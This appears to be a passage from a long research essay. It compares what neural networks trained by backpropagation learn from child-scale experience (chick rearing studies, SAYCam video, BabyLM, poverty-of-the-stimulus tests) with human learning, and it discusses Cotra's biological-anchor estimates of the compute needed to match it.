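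Two other learning methods gave the same pattern with smaller effects. The advantage shrank with longer training, so the natural order may speed up learning without raising the level a model can eventually reach. Faster learning could still matter a great deal to a child, who sees each moment once. Sheybani and colleagues cite work in which the order of examples matters more for learners that process a continuous stream than for those that go through a fixed data set repeatedly. This difference does not depend on how accurately the learner assigns credit.

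### Starting small in language

The best-known claim that a limited start helps learning concerns grammar. Jeffrey Elman (1993), in *Learning and development in neural networks*, trained a small recurrent network to predict the next word in sentences from an artificial language. Some sentences contained embedded clauses, as in "the dogs that the girl feeds run", where the network has to remember "dogs" to predict "run" rather than "runs". The network failed when trained on the whole language from the start. It succeeded when Elman began with simple sentences and gradually added complex ones, or when he used the full language but limited the network's memory at first and then extended it, much as a child's memory grows with age. Many people concluded that children learn grammar well because their memories are short.

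Douglas Rohde and David Plaut (1999) could not reproduce the advantage of starting small. In *Language acquisition in the absence of explicit negative evidence*, they reported that similar networks learned such languages when trained on the full range of sentences from the beginning. When they made the language more like English by adding rules about which nouns make sense with which verbs, starting small made learning worse.

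They traced the disagreement mainly to the starting weights, which in Elman's networks were very close to zero. When the forward weights are that small, backpropagation delivers almost no error to the hidden layer, so the layer hardly changes. Networks with larger starting weights tended to learn simple patterns before complex ones without anyone sorting the sentences for them. Sorting could do harm because of the added rules of meaning. If dogs bark and girls don't, remembering the subject across an embedded clause gives a network extra help in predicting the verb, and it can't learn this from simple sentences alone.

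The dispute also bears on credit assignment. Both studies used networks that passed errors back through only one time step, which is a crude way to learn how words several steps apart are related. Even these networks did not need a limited start. The problem that starting small had solved for Elman arises only in methods that send errors back through the forward weights, and feedback alignment does not do this.

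### Does a timetable help weak rules more?

The experiments with waves, the Vogelsang experiments and the infant videos show that learners with exact gradients benefit from early training of this kind. None of them applied the same timetable to an approximate learning rule, so they can't show which kind of learner gains more. In *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks*, Kleinman, Achille and Soatto (2023) found that early deficits can have lasting effects even in networks with no activation function, which are among the simplest deep learners. Sensitivity to early experience therefore doesn't require an approximate learning rule or any special brain chemistry.

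Engineers are already copying the order of early visual experience when they train neural networks. *Mimicking Human Visual Development for Learning Robust Image Representations* (2025) proposes a training routine that starts with heavily blurred pictures and halves the blur at each stage, with each stage longer than the one before. *Helpless infants are learning a foundation model* proposes that the whole helpless period of infancy is equivalent to pretraining in machine learning, which benefits larger networks more. If these comparisons are right, machines that learn by backpropagation can also get a large part of what development contributes.

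Studies that used other kinds of learning rule are much smaller. In *Evolving Self-Assembling Neural Networks*, Plantec, Pedersen and colleagues (2024) gave networks of at most 64 neurons a period of spontaneous activity before they had to balance a pole on a moving cart. Each synapse changed according to the states of the two neurons it connected and the latest reward, though the neurons could also draw on information from the rest of the network. An evolutionary search over 10,000 generations tuned the learning rule together with the spontaneous activity.

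A random controller drops the pole after about 20 steps. Networks with spontaneous activity before birth could often balance it on their first attempt, before receiving any reward. Networks without this activity could do so only when the evolutionary search ran five times longer. For roughly the first 2,000 generations, the search improved only this inborn skill, and the ability to learn during a lifetime appeared later. Plantec and colleagues did not compare their rule with backpropagation, so their result can't settle the question either.

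The pretraining on random noise described earlier is the clearest case of preparation making up for a weak learning rule, because it corrects misaligned feedback, a problem backpropagation doesn't have. But no one has shown that retinal waves align feedback paths.

Staggering when the brain's layers learn might help a weak learning rule in a different way. If each layer learns during its own critical period and then stabilises, the next layer receives steady inputs, and no error has to travel through a long chain of changing layers. In *Developmental plasticity rules facilitate representation learning*, Delrocq, Wu and colleagues (2025) studied such schedules in a model of the visual system whose learning rule uses only signals available at each synapse. In an earlier version of the work, *Critical periods support representation learning in a model of cortical processing*, staggered critical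 periods improved the quality and stability of what the network learned.

Such a schedule may help backpropagation less. In Vogelsang and colleagues' networks, the early layers settled before the later ones without any schedule. Lowering the learning rate halfway through training, to imitate the brain's declining plasticity, improved accuracy by at most six percentage points, and it also helped networks that had not started with blurred pictures. An inherited schedule might therefore give a brain with a local learning rule an ordering that gradient descent largely produces by itself. Of all the ways a timetable could help, this one is the most likely to compensate for weak credit assignment. Testing it would require training the same network with and without staggered periods under both kinds of rule.

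## What gradient-trained networks learn from a child's or newborn animal's experience

The most direct way to find out what evolved priors contribute is to train a network without them. Researchers give the network the same experience as a child or young animal, train it by backpropagation, and see what it still can't do. The comparison is imperfect because the network has exact gradients as well as lacking the animal's priors. If it does as well as the animal, a machine with exact gradients evidently doesn't need those priors for that skill. The animal may still need them, since the compensation view predicts the same result if evolved structure makes up for the animal's less precise learning rule. If the network does worse, it could be missing a prior, a better general way of learning, or some part of the experience that the researchers failed to copy.

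### Chicks and transformers in a world with one object

Chicks allow the best-controlled version of this test, because a researcher can determine everything a chick sees from hatching. Justin Wood hatched chicks in darkness and raised each one alone in a chamber whose only objects were virtual ones on two screens. For the first week, the chick saw a single object rotating through a 60-degree range. In the second week, that object appeared on one screen, often from an angle the chick had never seen, and an unfamiliar object appeared on the other. A trial counted as correct if the chick spent more time with its own object. The task was hard because rotating one of these objects can change its image more than swapping it for the other does. The chicks recognised their object from all 11 new ranges of view.

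For *Are Vision Transformers More Data Hungry Than Newborn Visual Systems?*, Pandey, Wood and Wood (2023) built a copy of the chamber in a video game engine and moved a simulated chick around it. They recorded 80,000 small images for each of four versions of the chick's world and trained transformers on them from random starting weights. The training used no labels, and its main objective was the one the same laboratory later used with retinal waves. They then froze each network and trained a simple classifier on its output to tell the two objects apart.

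When the classifier learned from 11 of the 12 viewpoint ranges and was tested on the twelfth, the transformers did as well as the chicks or better. When it learned from only one range, which is closer to what a chick gets, they did about as well as the chicks. Accuracy rose steadily as the number of training images increased from zero to 80,000, and nine-layer networks needed no more images than three-layer networks.

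The amounts of experience were also roughly comparable. Pandey and colleagues cite an estimate that visual systems learn from about ten images a second. At that rate, a chick that sleeps half the time gets about 430,000 images on its first day and about 3 million in a week. The network had nearly 40 times fewer distinct images than the chick gets in a week, but it saw each one 100 times, for a total of 8 million presentations. These differences are much smaller than the thousandfold gap in experience between children and language models.

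The classifier is the weak point of the comparison because it learned from labelled pictures of both objects, while a chick gets no labels and never sees the second object before the test. Pandey and colleagues also tried a readout that used no labels, and it did better than chance, which is a lower bar than matching the chicks. A chick also has an inherited urge to stay near the first object it sees, which the network didn't need. Without that urge, the chick might recognise the object and ignore it. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a learner can acquire the features for recognising an object without inherited knowledge of objects. It has little bearing on the evolved objectives that Marblestone and Byrnes emphasise, because the researchers supplied the network's task.

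In later work from the laboratory, *Parallel development of object recognition in newborn chicks and deep neural networks*, Pandey, Lee and colleagues (2024) report the same result for both transformers and convolutional networks, and argue that visual development is a blind process of fitting whatever the eyes take in. *Common visual learning constraints in transformers and newborn brains*, also from the laboratory, uses line drawings to test whether networks share the chicks' failures as well as their successes. This is a better test because very different learners can succeed at the same task but are less likely to fail in the same places.

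*Object permanence in newborn chicks is robust against opposing evidence* (2024), however, describes 16 chicks raised in similar chambers and fed grain, because a heap of grain doesn't keep its shape as an object does. The chicks understood that objects persist when out of sight, despite evidence against it. A network that simply fits its input should have learned that objects don't persist. Chicks may therefore need few priors to recognise an object, yet have a strong prior about whether it still exists.

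### A few hours from one child's camera

The SAYCam recordings capture some of what three children saw. The children wore head cameras for about two hours a week from the age of about six months to two and a half years. One of them, known as S, contributed 194 hours, according to *Do Blind Spots Matter for Word-Referent Mapping?* (2025).

Orhan, Gupta and Lake (2020), in *Self-supervised learning through the eyes of a child*, trained networks without labels on headcam video of young children's experience, and the networks developed powerful high-level visual features. Orhan and Lake (2023), in *Learning high-level visual representations from a child's perspective without strong inductive biases*, trained separate networks on each child's video, using the most generic designs they could. They concluded that broadly useful visual features are "robustly learnable" from a sample of one child's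 experience.

In 2024, Wai Keen Vong and colleagues trained a network on both images and words, using 61 hours of video from a single child, according to *EgoBabyVLM* (2026). One half of the network processes images and the other processes speech transcripts. Training makes the two halves give similar codes to a picture and an utterance that occurred together, and different codes to pairs that didn't. To test a word, the researchers can check whether its code is closer to the codes of pictures of the right thing than to those of other pictures. The network learned to link words to what they refer to without being told which part of an utterance named which part of a scene.

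These results are impressive because the networks learned a good deal from far less data than a child receives. A child who is awake for 12 hours a day has about 8,800 waking hours between the ages of six months and two and a half years, so 194 hours is about 2% of that time and 61 hours is less than 1%.

However, the tests cover much less than a child can do. Labeled-S, one of the standard test sets, has 58,000 frames in 26 categories, all from child S's own video. A network can do well on it by learning to recognise this family's chairs and toys, without learning what chairs have in common. A child of two and a half typically knows hundreds of words and combines them into sentences, while a network that only matches words to pictures can't produce a sentence.

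Researchers also often clean the data in ways that help the learner. For example, *BabyVLM-V2* (2025) used only 138 of SAYCam's 478 hours for training. It dropped clips with unreliable transcripts and clips whose words and pictures didn't match well enough according to X-CLIP, an existing network trained on other data to compare video with text. The filtering therefore did part of a child's task of working out when people are talking about something in view.

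Larger video collections should make it easier to tell whether a finding is general or specific to one household. BabyView, which *EgoBabyVLM* uses, has more than 800 hours of video from 31 children.

### Language from 100 million words

The BabyLM challenge, an annual competition since 2023, runs the same kind of test on language. Entrants train a model on at most 100 million words in the "strict" track, about what a young adolescent has heard, or 10 million in the "strict-small" track, near the low end of estimates for a five-year-old. Since 2025, the rules have also limited training to the equivalent of ten passes through the data. Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues (2026) explain in *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* that more passes had been improving scores, and that hundreds of exposures to every sentence are nothing like what a child experiences.

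*Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) covers the latest complete round, which had two further tracks, one with captioned images and one in which a larger model could give feedback. The table gives the average score, out of 100, of each track's best new entry and best baseline on language tasks. The organisers trained the baselines, mostly from earlier winning designs.

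| Track | Best new entry | Best baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Strict (100 million words) | 58.4 | 63.0 |
| Strict-small (10 million words) | 58.3 | 57.3 |
| With images | 49.0 | 55.8 |
| With feedback from a larger model | 54.4 | 54.1 |

No entry beat the strict baseline, GPT-BERT, which won in 2024. It learns both by predicting the next word, as ordinary language models do, and by filling in words that the trainer has hidden, as an older family of models does. The best new entry in the strict track fills in hidden words using a diffusion method, and the best in the strict-small track hides the words that are hardest for the model to predict. In each case, a better training objective improved the results.

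Arranging the data from simple to complex was again the most popular idea, but the best entries again used other methods. Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026), in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax*, note that entrants have sorted text by sentence length, variety of vocabulary and grammatical depth without consistent gains. This fits Rohde and Plaut's finding that networks don't need to start small, and suggests that the benefit of showing infant video in age order may not carry over to text.

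How close the best models come to people depends heavily on the test. BLiMP, the most common one, has 67,000 pairs of sentences that differ in one point of grammar, and a model is right when it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability. Guessing scores 50%, and individual adults score nearly 90%. According to Bazin and colleagues, GPT-BERT reached 81% with 10 million words and 86% with 100 million, though this was before the limit on passes. The remaining gap on this test is small, and training on 10 million words was enough to cover most of the distance between guessing and adult scores.

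Other tests show much larger gaps. EWoK tests everyday knowledge of the world, also with pairs of alternatives. *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) reports that the best EWoK score on the strict track's 2026 leaderboard was 59.5% when its model was submitted. A study that won an award from Charpentier and colleagues tested whether models notice when a speaker breaks the conventions of conversation, and found that models trained on 100 million words fall well short of children. Charpentier and colleagues also found that models trained on this much text can't reliably pick up a task from instructions or examples in a prompt. They cite evidence that the internal circuits for this appear only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, at least 25 times the strict limit. Large language models learn fastest this way, so gradient training on a child's amount of data has not yet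 produced a quick learner, even though children learn quickly well before they hear 100 million words.

### Rules that children learn from almost no examples

Linguists have long argued that children know rules of grammar that their input hardly ever illustrates. For example, to turn "The man who did read the book will leave" into a question, an English speaker moves "will", which belongs to the main clause, and not "did", which comes first. By one count, sentences that would show a child the difference make up less than 0.1% of child-directed speech, yet children consistently apply the right rule from about age four and a half. Noam Chomsky concluded that people must be born with constraints on which grammars they consider. This is the best-known argument for an inherited prior in human learning.

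*A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* (Yang, Bisazza and colleagues, 2026) tested four such rules in small transformers trained on 10 to 100 million words. In the training sets of up to 50 million words, about three-quarters of the text was transcribed speech. "Islands" are parts of a sentence that a question word can't come from, as in the ungrammatical "Who did he trust Jack after seeing?". "Binding" determines who "herself" refers to. The last rule allows "When do you wanna laugh?" but not "Who do you wanna laugh?". The table gives the percentage of sentence pairs that each model got right. The last column is for GPT-2, an older OpenAI model with the same design, trained on 40 gigabytes of text.

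| Rule | Age at which children show it | 10 million words | 50 million | 100 million | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Islands | 3 to 6 | 68 | 76 | 82 | 95 |
| Question formation | 3 to 5 | 55 | 54 | 52 | 79 |
| Binding | 3 to 6 | 53 | 62 | 73 | 78 |
| "Wanna" | 3½ to 4 | 65 | 75 | 92 | 44 |

The networks learned something about most of these rules, and removing every sentence that directly illustrated the rules made no consistent difference. Other kinds of sentence must therefore indirectly provide some of the evidence that Chomsky thought was missing. But accuracy on question formation stayed close to chance however much child-scale text the networks had. GPT-2 reached 79% after training on roughly 7 billion words, more than 100 times what a five-year-old hears even on the highest estimates. It fails on "wanna" because written text rarely contains the word. Yang and colleagues warn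 that these percentages can't be compared directly with those from studies of children, which use different methods, but children clearly learn most of these rules from fewer words.

Yang and colleagues then gave their model trained on 10 million words priors that might help. In one version, the network was first trained on an artificial language of nested symbols, to bias it towards structure within structure. In another, they tied its attention to each sentence's grammatical tree. In a third, its attention strongly favoured recent words at first, and they gradually relaxed this to imitate a child's growing memory. These priors improved grammar in general, but they didn't consistently help with the four rules, and different priors helped with different rules.

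This result is evidence against the simplest form of the compensation view, in which a general preference for hierarchy is enough to make up for imprecise learning. It doesn't rule out a more specific prior, or one that only works in a learner that hears, sees and acts.

### How equal the experience really is

The networks in all of these comparisons lacked the evolved start, but their architectures are priors that engineers designed. In the chick experiment, convolutional networks outperformed the main type of transformer by 7.3%, and Pandey and colleagues think the convolutional networks' built-in assumptions about images may be the reason. On BLiMP, GPT-2's design reached 75% with 100 million words, 11 points below GPT-BERT, whereas ten times as much data gained GPT-BERT only 5 points. A good choice of objective and architecture apparently helped more than a tenfold increase in data, although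 GPT-BERT also trained on different text, which may explain part of its lead.

Engineers found those designs by trying many. BabyLM has run for four years, and its strict-small leaderboard recently had 127 entries. This search is an outer loop in the sense used earlier, and its winners have built on what previous entrants learned. The organisers limit tuning to the tests by keeping some of them secret until two weeks before the deadline, but the published tests still influence which designs entrants choose.

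The training text also differs from what a child hears, in ways that make the networks' results look better. An entry in the strict track can process a billion words in total, counting repeats, while a child hears each sentence once. Bazin and colleagues found no agreement on what a child-like corpus should contain. Speech directed at children made up only about 10% of the 2024 winner's training data, and the 2025 winner in the strict-small track used none. Some corpora include TinyStories, a set of short stories written by an AI system that had far more data, so the small model learns partly from that system's output.

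Other differences favor children, who hear tone of voice, see what people are pointing at, and ask questions. They also choose where to look, and so produce their own training data, while the simulated chick's network learned passively from recorded images. These differences could account for part of the language gap without any difference in priors, though sight can't be essential for grammar, because blind children learn to talk. BabyLM's attempts to add images and feedback have not helped so far. Choshen and colleagues report that no entry with feedback outperformed those in the strict track, and no entry with images beat the baselines. This is weak evidence about children, because the feedback came from a larger model that scored stories, which is a poor substitute for a parent, and the image track supplied pictures in a fixed form that may have held models back.

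The kind of training text seems to matter little on BLiMP. Copies of GPT-2 trained on 4.3 million words of conversation with children scored the same as copies trained on as many words of Wikipedia. Bazin and colleagues take this as a sign that networks and infants learn differently, since a good model of a child should benefit from a child's input. They may be right, but the test may also be at fault. BLiMP was not designed around children's vocabulary, and it would miss much of what children learn from conversation, such as when to use a sentence.

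The human scores are uncertain as well. BLiMP's baseline comes from 20 paid adults who each judged 335 pairs of sentences, and pooling their answers raises it from nearly 90% to 96%. Choosing the better of two sentences is also easier than noticing a mistake in a single sentence, which people do all the time. At noticing mistakes, the best models may be further from people than the four-point gap suggests.

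### What the gaps imply, skill by skill

The conclusion that few priors were needed is safest for object recognition, where the gap between networks and newborn chicks is small. A network with generic assumptions about images and exact gradients can learn from a newborn's visual world what a newborn learns. If chicks have special priors for recognition, those priors may be making up for a cruder learning rule, as the compensation view holds, but a machine can do without them. The small gap also counts somewhat against the idea that brains learn better than backpropagation, at least for chicks, because better learning should have produced a larger gap. Sutskever credits evolution with people's ability in old skills such as vision, but evolution may deserve less credit for object recognition than he gives it. Object permanence is a likely exception to the conclusion about priors, and the child-video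 studies are too lenient to extend that conclusion to everything a toddler sees.

More data slowly closes the gap in grammar between networks and people, but simple priors don't close it. Both views can explain this. Only humans have language, so evolution may have given us a prior that other animals lack, but language is also recent, which left less time for a detailed prior to evolve. The BabyLM results rule out the strong claim on either side. Networks with no built-in grammar learn most of the distinctions in BLiMP, so people don't need an inherited grammar for those. The same networks do little better than guessing on question formation, so it hasn't yet been shown that the words a child hears are enough for a gradient learner.

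The gaps are largest in world knowledge, conversation and learning from a few examples. The networks' experience also differs most from a child's for these skills, so these gaps are the weakest evidence about priors. For example, a model trained only on text has missed most of what a toddler knows about cups.

The test that would best separate the two views is missing. It would give a network a child's whole experience up to the age of 12, followed by the same algebra lessons. Evolution can't have prepared anyone for algebra, so if the network still did much worse than the child, the gap would be hard to attribute to special-purpose priors. It would point to a better way of learning in the child or to very general priors. BabyLM's language tasks include no mathematics, and the head-camera recordings stop at around age two and a half, before school begins.

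## Does the brain's lifetime compute understate the cost of matching human learning?

Nobody has trained a network on a whole childhood, so attempts to estimate the compute needed to match human learning have had to start from the brain's own computation. The best-known is Cotra's 2020 report, which estimated how much compute it would take, with 2020 methods, to train a "transformative" model, one whose effect on the world would match the Industrial Revolution's. The estimate combines six hypotheses, which Cotra calls anchors because each starts from a biological quantity. Three start from the human brain's speed and extrapolate from how training compute grows with the size of artificial networks. The other three start from a human lifetime, the history of evolution and the human genome, and are the most relevant to how much compute it would take to replace what people inherit.

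### The lifetime anchor

Under the lifetime anchor, training a transformative model takes about as much computation as one person's brain performs while growing up. The starting point is the $10^{24}$ FLOP derived earlier. Cotra multiplied it by about 1,000, for four reasons:

- Models already needed far more experience than a person gets. By Cotra's count, GPT-3 had read about 100 human lifetimes' worth of text. OpenAI Five, which plays the video game Dota 2, had trained on 200 lifetimes of play, and DeepMind's AlphaStar, which plays StarCraft II, on 10,000.
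- A model that does more computation per second usually has more weights, and it needs more data to set them. Making a model ten times bigger therefore makes it about 100 times more expensive to train.
- Engineers compete worse with nature at making things than at running them. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, briefly compared human technologies with their natural counterparts. The human versions typically did 10 to 1,000 times worse on energy use and 1,000 to 100,000 times worse on the cost of manufacture. Lifetime compute is more like a cost of manufacture.
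- Babies may be born with priors that make learning faster.

Cotra expected the missing priors to require only "somewhat more computation", either because researchers might need trial and error to find out how to build them into a model, or because the model might need a fixed amount of extra learning at the start to catch up.

Cotra chose the factor of 1,000 "somewhat arbitrarily", with a standard deviation of five orders of magnitude, rather than by adding up the effects of the four reasons. The resulting median of $10^{27}$ FLOP is therefore a judgment about everything that might make machines less efficient than brains, not a measurement of what inherited priors are worth.

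The reasons also overlap. Models may need hundreds of lifetimes of experience because they lack priors, in which case the data gap already includes much of the compute needed to make up for the missing priors. Or they may need it because people have a better general method of learning, as Sutskever thinks. The gap would be the same size in either case, but engineers would have to fix different things to reduce it.

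The comparison with other technologies is the weakest of the four. Cotra used similar comparisons elsewhere in the report to estimate that 2020 algorithms were about 300 times less efficient than the brain. David Schneider-Joseph, a reader quoted in Scott Alexander's *Open Thread 422*, objected that most of these comparisons, such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves, had little to do with machine learning. He argued that they would have given much the same answer 20 years earlier or later.

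### Was a weight of 5% too low?

Cotra gave the lifetime anchor a weight of only 5%, largely because its implications seemed too good to be true. AlphaStar had used about $10^{23}$ FLOP, at a cost of around a million dollars. If the anchor were right, there was a good chance that a company could have trained a transformative model for between $30 million and $1 billion. Many companies could have afforded that, but none had done it. Cotra therefore ruled out requirements below $10^{23}$ FLOP and discounted those between $10^{23}$ and $10^{27}$, which removed about 30% of the anchor's probability.

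Cotra also thought the anchor could be right in only two ways, both unlikely. Either a model much smaller than the brain would have to be enough and be able to learn from tasks of 1 to 10 seconds each, or a brain-sized model would have to learn from far less data than existing trends implied.

The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo objected that the lifetime anchor's 5% weight was too low. He was puzzled that it got so little even after the thousandfold increase, which he read as entirely an allowance for what evolution gives people. Evolved priors were only one of four reasons for the increase, but his objection doesn't depend on that. He suggested treating evolution's $10^{41}$ FLOP as a loose upper limit and spreading 85% of one's confidence evenly over the orders of magnitude between what was already affordable and that limit. Each order of magnitude then gets about 5%, and the region around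 the lifetime anchor gets about 25%.

An even spread is a crude starting point, but it shows that a weight of 5% needs strong evidence that low requirements are unlikely. The evidence from companies' behaviour soon weakened because it depended on what they had tried by 2020. Within two years, some forecasters who had relied on the report thought the discount was no longer justified. In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022), Cotra moved the median date for transformative AI from 2050 to about 2040.

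The weight given to the lifetime anchor mattered less to Cotra's forecast than this dispute suggests. Alexander argues in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) that Cotra's main error was underestimating algorithmic progress, which reduces the compute needed for a given result. Cotra assumed gains of about 30% a year, based mainly on how quickly researchers had cut the compute needed to match an old image network, but the real figure was closer to 200%. In Alexander's account, keeping only the most plausible anchor, a brain-sized network that has to plan over hours or days, hardly changes the model's results. The lifetime anchor is still the natural place to start when estimating the compute needed to match human learning, because it is the only one based on how much computation a person uses to learn.

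### What evolution's computation paid for

The evolution anchor assumes that engineers would have to repeat the whole search that produced the brain. Cotra estimates that the first nervous systems appeared about 600 million years ago, or roughly $10^{16}$ seconds. For the rate, Cotra assumes that the average ancestor was like a nematode, a tiny worm, which performs about 10,000 FLOP per second, and that about $10^{21}$ of them were alive at any time. That makes $10^{25}$ FLOP per second:

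$$10^{16}\ \text{seconds} \times 10^{25}\ \text{FLOP per second} = 10^{41}\ \text{FLOP}$$

All human brains alive today together perform nearly as much, about $7 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP per second, but there have been billions of people for only a tiny fraction of that history.

*Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, by Ahuja and Schmidt, independently reaches a similar total by converting the energy that the Earth receives from the Sun into computation. That energy could have powered at most $6 \times 10^{40}$ FLOP at the efficiency of the human brain, or $2 \times 10^{40}$ at the efficiency of the whole human body. Both figures are meant as upper limits, because most animals presumably process information less efficiently than people do. They are slightly below Cotra's central estimate, but even a factor of five hardly matters for a number this uncertain.

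Evolution's total of $10^{41}$ FLOP is $10^{17}$ times lifetime compute, but it is a poor estimate of the compute needed to find the brain's priors, because evolution does not minimize computation. As Cotra points out, population size depends on how many animals a habitat can feed, not on how many are needed to test a mutation. Whether an animal reproduces is also a very noisy measure of how well its brain works, since a good learner may still die of an infection. Engineers can use smaller populations and test directly for the abilities they want.

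Evolution's computation also produced much that a learning machine doesn't need. Nearly all of it took place in worms and other small animals, and selection acted on muscles, skin and immune systems as well as on learning. The total would be far smaller if one counted only our own lineage since it split from that of chimpanzees, about 7 million years ago. With 100,000 ancestors alive at any time, each with a brain as fast as a modern one, it would be about $2 \times 10^{34}$ FLOP, several million times less than $10^{41}$. This doesn't measure the compute needed to produce human priors either, because it leaves out the earlier evolution of an animal that could already see, climb and learn. But it shows that the estimate depends strongly on what one counts.

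Artificial networks have learned some abilities with far less computation than evolution used. Training AlphaStar took about as much computation as all nervous systems together performed in a hundredth of a second, by Cotra's estimate of their rate. If machines needed as much computation as evolution did, AlphaStar should have been no more capable than the earliest animals with neurons. Cotra gave the evolution anchor a weight of 10% and put another 10% on the requirement being even higher.

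One objection is that $10^{41}$ FLOP could be too low. Nuño Sempere, a forecaster, pointed out that Cotra counts the computation inside the animals' nervous systems but not the computation needed to simulate their environment. Ahuja and Schmidt tried to estimate this and found it hard to make progress. A rough calculation shows why. Suppose we allow the environment 40% as much compute as the brains, or $4 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP per second. Spread over the Earth's surface, that is about $10^{12}$ FLOP per second for every 100 square metres, which is about what a good graphics card provides and might be plenty. But it is only about 4,000 FLOP per second for the surroundings of each of the $10^{21}$ worms. Allowing $10^{11}$ FLOP per second for each worm instead would raise the total to about $10^{48}$ FLOP.

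The same omission affects the lifetime anchor, though much less. A child's surroundings don't have to be computed, but a machine that had to learn by acting in a simulated world would need compute to run that world. Cotra thought that game-playing systems and their games used roughly similar amounts of computation, which suggests that including the environment might double the total. A model that learns from text or recorded video needs almost no compute for its environment.

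### The genome as settings rather than weights

Cotra's genome anchor assumes a model that does as much computation per second as the brain but has only as many weights as the genome has bytes, about 750 million. It treats a whole lifetime as something like a single training example, so training is still very long. Epoch AI's summary of Cotra's report gives the median estimate as about $10^{33}$ FLOP. Cotra gave this anchor a weight of 10% and doubted that researchers could soon design a network with so few weights for its size. A mouse's genome is about as big as a person's. If genome size determined the cost of training, a model that learned new video games as quickly as people do should have cost about $2 million in 2020, but nobody had built one.

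Byrnes, who thinks that most of the brain learns from scratch, rejected the comparison. An adult's brain contains what the person has learned as well as what the genome specified, so the genome's size is a poor guide to the finished brain's complexity. Byrnes instead compared one lifetime to one complete training run, an adult's synapses to the trained weights, and the genome to the hyperparameters. Hyperparameters are the settings engineers choose before training, such as the learning rate and the number of layers.

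On this account, the compute needed to replace evolution is the compute needed to find good settings. Byrnes guessed, "not based on anything in particular", that this would take 10 to 100 full runs, or $10^{25}$ to $10^{26}$ FLOP. The guess reflects how companies work when they don't have enough compute to try thousands of settings at full size. They experiment on small models and extrapolate. OpenAI apparently trained the largest version of GPT-3 only once.

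The estimate is attractive because it assumes engineers have to find an inherited design only once, but it relies heavily on the small experiments. Choosing the best of 100 runs settles fewer than seven yes-or-no design questions, since $2^7$ is 128. All the other choices must come from theory, from tests that use less compute, or from measurements taken during the runs. That seems realistic if evolution supplied a handful of learning rates and a general architecture. It seems much less realistic if people learn well because of a thousand lines' worth of carefully chosen rewards, as Marblestone suspects, particularly if the value of some of those rewards becomes clear only after years of experience.

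Byrnes's figure also rests on the assumption that engineers already have a learning algorithm that could match a person with $10^{24}$ FLOP once they had tuned it. Whether backpropagation is that algorithm depends on how it compares with whatever the brain uses.

### Setting missing priors against exact gradients

A simple formula can weigh the priors that a machine lacks against its better learning signal. It is only an illustration, and nobody has measured either factor:

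$$\text{cost} = 10^{24}\ \text{FLOP} \times \frac{P}{G}$$

$P$ is the factor by which starting without the brain's priors increases the computation a learner needs. $G$ is the factor by which following exact gradients instead of the brain's own rule reduces it. The table gives the FLOP needed for a few values of $P$ and $G$.

| | $G = 1$ | $G = 10$ | $G = 100$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $P = 1$ | $10^{24}$ | $10^{23}$ | $10^{22}$ |
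| $P = 10$ | $10^{25}$ | $10^{24}$ | $10^{23}$ |
| $P = 1{,}000$ | $10^{27}$ | $10^{26}$ | $10^{25}$ |

The brain's lifetime compute understates the compute needed to match human learning only if $P$ is larger than $G$. If $G = 100$, a machine needs ten times as much compute as a brain when $P = 1{,}000$, and a tenth as much when $P = 10$.

We can't determine from human performance which cell we are in, because every cell describes people who learn equally well from the same $10^{24}$ FLOP. A person with excellent priors and a poor learning rule could have the same childhood and adult abilities as one with modest priors and a very good rule, so the fact that people learn quickly shows only that the combination works.

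Other evidence can narrow the range. The cosine formula from the networks with inexact error signals gives $G$ from the angle between the brain's weight changes and the gradient. $G$ is 1.2 at 25 degrees and about 33 at 80 degrees. If the cortex had only a broadcast reward to learn from, $G$ would be vastly larger, but the cortex could hardly have learned anything in a lifetime. If the neuron-specific signals that Harnett's group found in mice are typical and do train synapses, $G$ is probably small. It could even be below 1, as Sutskever's view implies if people's advantage lies in the learning method itself. A $G$ below 1 would make the lifetime figure too low even if people inherited no useful priors.

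Equal-data tests are the best evidence on $P$, and they suggest that it varies greatly between skills. It seems to be small for recognising an object, where networks do about as well as newborn chicks, and larger for grammatical rules such as how to form questions in English.

$P$ should include only priors that would also help a learner with exact gradients. If evolution matched the brain's feedback paths to its forward ones, or gave the fish's middle layer wiring that gets the sign of each correction right, a machine trained with backpropagation loses nothing by lacking those priors, because it already has exact feedback. If evolution contributed only priors of that kind, $P$ would be 1 and the $10^{24}$ FLOP estimate would, if anything, be too high. The estimate is too low only to the extent that evolution supplied something backpropagation doesn't, such as useful assumptions about the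 world, good objectives or a good order of experience. Evidence that inherited structure makes up for a weak learning rule therefore doesn't by itself show that machines will need more compute.

The formula also treats $P$ and $G$ as independent, which they may not be. Training on random noise helped feedback alignment much more than it could have helped backpropagation, so the value of a prior can depend on the learning rule. The starting figure is also uncertain by a factor of about 100 in either direction, so even a tenfold difference between $P$ and $G$ is smaller than that uncertainty.

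### Costs paid once and costs paid on every run

The two ways in which Cotra thought missing priors might cost compute belong in different places. Trial and error in design is a one-off cost, while extra learning at the start is a cost of each run. If $S$ is the computation spent on the search for a good design, then training $n$ models from scratch costs

$$S + n \times 10^{24} \times \frac{P}{G}$$

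Suppose the search takes $10^{26}$ FLOP and each training run takes $10^{25}$. The first model then requires $1.1 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP, but the tenth requires only another $10^{25}$ because the search doesn't have to be repeated. A lifetime figure of $10^{24}$ FLOP would therefore understate the compute needed by a factor of 110 for the first model and 10 for the tenth.

Lifetime compute covers a single run of learning, by a child who inherits a brain design that evolution has already produced. The fair comparison for $10^{24}$ FLOP is therefore the final training run, after engineers have found a design that works. Adding the compute used in their failed experiments would count the search for the machine's design but not the evolutionary search for the brain's.

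Engineers also need to do the catch-up training only once. After a network has learned that objects persist and that sentences have structure, they can start the next network from its weights, whereas an animal can't copy its learned connections into its young. A company can also run a million copies of the finished model, while a million people must each perform their own $10^{24}$ FLOP, or $10^{30}$ in all. Even a training run of $10^{27}$ FLOP comes to $10^{21}$ FLOP per copy, a thousandth of the compute used in a human childhood.

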